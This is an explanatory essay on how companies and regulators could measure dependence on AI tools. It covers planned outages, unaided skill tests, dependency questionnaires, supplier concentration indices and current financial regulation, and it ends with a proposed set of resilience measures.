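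Planned outages would avoid most of the problems of natural ones. If a company picks the teams at random, a busy morning can't cause the outage, and the company knows exactly who lost the tool. It could block one supplier on some days and every AI service on others, which would show how much of its resilience comes from switching suppliers. With 10 percent variation between afternoons, detecting a 5 percent fall would take about 63 team-afternoons with the tool and 63 without. If twenty teams each lost access for one afternoon a month, the company would have enough data in just over three months.

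Some test outages should be unannounced, because people who know the date can put difficult work off until the next day. Others could cut off a small group's access to AI for a week, to see whether help from colleagues and manual procedures are still enough once the postponed work comes due.

In fault injection, a related technique, engineers deliberately make one part of a system fail. They might block every request to one company's model and check that their software switches to another. The technique is inexpensive, and engineers can often run it on a test copy without disturbing customers. According to Google's handbook, it serves a different purpose from planned outages. It tests whether a known fallback works, whereas a planned outage can reveal dependence that nobody had noticed. Fault injection also tests only the software, so staff may still be unable to do the work if the second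 model fails too.

### Testing people without the tool

A planned outage measures what a team gets done with help from colleagues and manual procedures, while a periodic test without AI measures what each person can do. Meng proposes such tests for professionals, and repeating them could reveal a slow decline in ability that a single outage can't.

The tests would need to be equally difficult each year, and long enough to be reliable. Someone who solves 80 percent of 40 problems could score about 17 points higher or lower the next year through chance alone. The average score of 100 people varies much less, so the same test could detect a change of about 2.5 points in it. An employer could use the average to see whether a department's skill was fading, but shouldn't conclude from one poor score that an employee's skill had declined.

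Testing everyone for an hour a year takes little working time, although writing and marking realistic problems takes more. The results would be misleading if people didn't try, as may have happened in the chatbot experiments where correct answers didn't affect pay. Testing individuals also misses the organization's fallbacks. For example, ten programmers might all fail a test on an old program while an eleventh, who wrote it, could repair it in an afternoon.

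### What questionnaires measure

Questionnaires are much cheaper, and researchers have produced many. *LLM-D12* (Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) presents a 12-statement scale developed with 526 people in Britain. Respondents rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 6. Half the statements, such as "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions", concern instrumental dependency, and the other half the model as a companion.

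A questionnaire can distinguish between finding a model useful and feeling uneasy without it. When Yankouskaya and colleagues tested their first list of 26 statements, agreement that the model improved people's work averaged 4.6, while agreement that they felt uneasy making decisions without it averaged 2.8. The researchers also point out that a high score doesn't necessarily mean anything is wrong.

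To validate the scale, they compared its scores with answers about internet addiction, attitudes to AI, enjoyment of difficult thinking and trust in the model. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (Tran, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026) reports similar comparisons with 386 people in Spain. The Spanish version's internal consistency was 0.89 out of a maximum of 1, so people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others. This does not show that people with high scores would do worse in an outage. Both teams validated the questionnaire against other questionnaires, without taking the model away from anyone.

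The LLM Dependence Scale, by Zewei Li and colleagues, has 18 statements and separates "functional" from "existential" dependence. In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) argue that its functional part mostly measures trust in the model's answers, which needn't impair anyone. They reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that almost all relied on surveys. One study borrowed seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction. In another study, people who scored as dependent doubted their own skills when they couldn't use AI, but the studies that examined actual skills had conflicting results.

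*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), another review, reports that higher scores on a third questionnaire, the Generative AI Dependency Scale, were associated with lower task performance. That is more relevant than a correlation with internet addiction, but people who find the tasks hard may use AI more. The review recommends measuring trust, reliance and dependency separately, though ordinary users don't always distinguish them. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults counted habitual use and delegation as part of dependence, along with losing ability.

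Oh and colleagues ran a diary study in which people gave up language models for four days. They used LLM-D12 only to choose participants, though the study could also have tested whether scores predict behavior. Instrumental scores ranged from 16 to 30 out of a possible 36. The participant with the lowest score used a language model more than 20 times a day, while the two who used one least, six to ten times a day, scored 25 and 26. The scale therefore measures something other than frequency of use, though ten participants are too few to show what.

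Researchers could run a better study simply by giving the questionnaire to employees shortly before a planned outage and comparing the scores with how far each person's output fell. About 85 people would be enough to detect a moderate correlation of 0.3. Until someone does this, employers can use questionnaires to find people who feel anxious or attached, but not to predict whether the work would get done.

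Activity logs avoid the problem of self-report. *PAUSE* (2026) describes Padmakumar and colleagues' Offloading Score, which uses logs to reconstruct how someone would have done a task without AI and estimates the share of mental effort that AI took over. The researchers validated it with 40 programmers. The score measures reliance in more detail than login counts do, but someone who hands over 80 percent of the effort may still be able to do the whole task without AI.

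### Counting suppliers

Measures of supplier concentration show how many fallbacks a single failure could remove. The commonly used Herfindahl–Hirschman index sums the squares of the suppliers' shares. A company that sends half its AI work to each of two models scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, compared with 1 if it used only one model. But if both models run in the same data center, the score for data centers is 1. The company should calculate the index separately for models, clouds and networks, because the highest score may point to a common-cause failure that the other scores don't reflect.

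The index uses data from contracts, so it is easy to calculate wherever suppliers disclose whose computers they use. But it would rank a bank with three suppliers and no one who can do the work by hand as safer than a bank with one supplier and well-trained staff, even though the second bank may cope better with an outage.

### What authorities ask for now

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, covered both direct indicators and proxies in its October 2025 report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*. The summary highlights three features of reliance on a few AI suppliers: how critical their services are, how concentrated the market is, and how easily firms could replace the suppliers. These features approximate dependence, but none of them measures what a bank can still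 do without the service.

Monitoring is also still at an "early stage", according to the board's report, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025). Authorities find dependence on outside suppliers particularly hard to track because data are scarce and suppliers disclose little. But Pengkai Lin, an accounting professor, told Chong that the board had cited his team's work on ChatGPT outages and stock trading as an example of how to measure AI's effect on price volatility.

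The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, report major incidents, test their systems and have exit plans for services that support critical functions. The incident reports record failures, and the register shows which suppliers a firm relies on. The tests and exit plans come closer to measuring dependence, but evidence that a firm's systems can recover doesn't show that its staff could work without AI in the meantime.

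British regulators require banks, insurers and some other financial firms to set an impact tolerance for each important service. The tolerance is the most disruption to the service that customers or the financial system could bear, usually expressed as a length of time. Since March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within it in severe but plausible scenarios. The tolerance supplies the minimum that a fallback ratio needs, so this rule comes closest of these rules to measuring dependence. It isn't specific to AI, so a bank would learn about its dependence on AI only if one of its scenarios removed the AI and left people to do the work.

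The OECD's online monitor of AI incidents measures only failure. For chatbot outages, it gives the number of complaints but no figures for lost work. Its explanations are AI-generated, don't represent the OECD's official views, and are inconsistent. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Experiences Brief Service Outage* records more than 2,000 reports and states that Claude is not critical infrastructure. OECD's *Global ChatGPT Outage Disrupts Service Worldwide* (2026) records about 250 complaints and classes the harm as disruption to critical infrastructure. The monitor may be useful for finding outages, but a rise in its count wouldn't show that people had become more dependent.

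### Objections to deliberate tests

An employer that switches off a working tool loses output, but the loss can be small. If AI raises a team's output by 15 percent, losing that whole gain for three hours reduces the team's output for the quarter by less than 0.1 percent. Even stopping all work for those three hours would reduce it by only about 0.6 percent. The average is less reassuring when the harm falls on customers or patients who never agreed to take part. Hospitals should test staff on simulated cases, as airlines do, and any employer needs a way to turn the tool back on at once.

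Firms might also train for the test. Some of that is desirable, because an employee who practices the manual procedure before a planned outage will also know it in a real one. Training becomes a problem when everyone knows which procedure will be tested and when. Varying the timing, the task and the failed service would help. Measuring output over the whole week would also keep managers from improving their results by moving hard work to another day. Fining firms for poor results would give them a reason to choose easy tests, so a regulator could instead require them to run tests and fix the problems they find.

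The risk of false reassurance is harder to address, because good results from one afternoon don't show how people would cope in the second week of an outage, and no statistical correction can change that. A company should therefore report the test's duration with each result, for example "above the minimum for three hours", and test a small group for longer wherever a long outage would do serious harm. Even the longer test is limited, because everyone in the group knows that the tool will come back.

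### Which skills are worth keeping

A fourth objection is that people are often right to let a skill lapse. A test that counted every lost skill as a failure would push employers to pay for practice that nobody needs.

The decision depends on how much time practice takes and how much it would save. Suppose ten employees need a combined 100 hours of practice a year to stay able to do a task by hand. The company expects one two-week outage in 20 years, when their skill would save 1,000 hours of work. That averages 50 hours a year, which is less than the practice takes. If only two of them practiced, practice would take 20 hours a year. They would do the most urgent work first and might save 600 hours in the outage, or 30 a year. The company should therefore have only two employees keep practicing.

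The time needed to relearn a skill matters too. If employees could relearn it in two days from good instructions, the company can keep the instructions and skip the practice. If it takes years to learn and the last person who could teach it is about to retire, mistakenly letting it lapse is much harder to reverse. Meng warns that some practical knowledge may be impossible to recover.

There is a stronger case for maintaining the skills to check AI's work, because people need them even when the service is running. A programmer who can recognize a bad repair is protected against both a hidden decline in the tool and a confident mistake. It is less clear how much unaided practice this takes. A programmer who has never fixed a fault by hand may not know where to look, although an editor can judge a novel without being able to write one. Employers could test this by putting errors into AI-written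 work and checking whether employees with more unaided practice find more of them.

In the main version of Meng's model, the most skilled people gain most from AI, use it most and eventually know less than people who started out less skilled. Meng notes that the result reverses if AI helps less skilled people more, as it did in the customer-support study. Since nobody knows which pattern holds in a given job, a company should test its experts as well as its beginners.

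### A small set of measures

The following measures synthesize the evidence, but no regulator or researcher has proposed them as a set. Each is tied to a decision, because an indicator is worth collecting only if it could change someone's plans.

| Measure | How often | Decision it would inform |
|---|---|---|
| Output of known users during each outage and over the following week | Every outage | Whether to pay for a second supplier |
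| Fallback ratio for each essential service, with all AI switched off | Every three months, with an occasional longer test | Whether to add staff, improve manual procedures or hand less work to AI |
| Unaided test of a few chosen skills, including finding errors in AI's work | Once a year | Whom to train, and what to practice |
| Map of the models, clouds and networks behind each AI service | Whenever a contract changes | Which second supplier would fail for different reasons |

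The fallback ratio should carry the most weight, because it is the only one of the four that compares what people can do with what they need to do. A company could set a warning level above 1, such as 1.2, to allow time to train people before the ratio falls below the minimum. The right level depends on how long a remedy takes. If hiring and training take a year and the ratio has been falling by 0.1 a year, a warning at 1.05 would come too late.

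A small firm could start with the map and one afternoon without AI. Most of the work is agreeing on the minimum, which managers may never have written down.

Regulators could make the first measure much more accurate by requiring AI providers to publish the start and end times of every serious outage, its cause, and the share of requests that failed on each route and in each region. Providers already have most of these figures. Researchers could use them to combine results from many companies and detect effects that one company's outages are too few to reveal.
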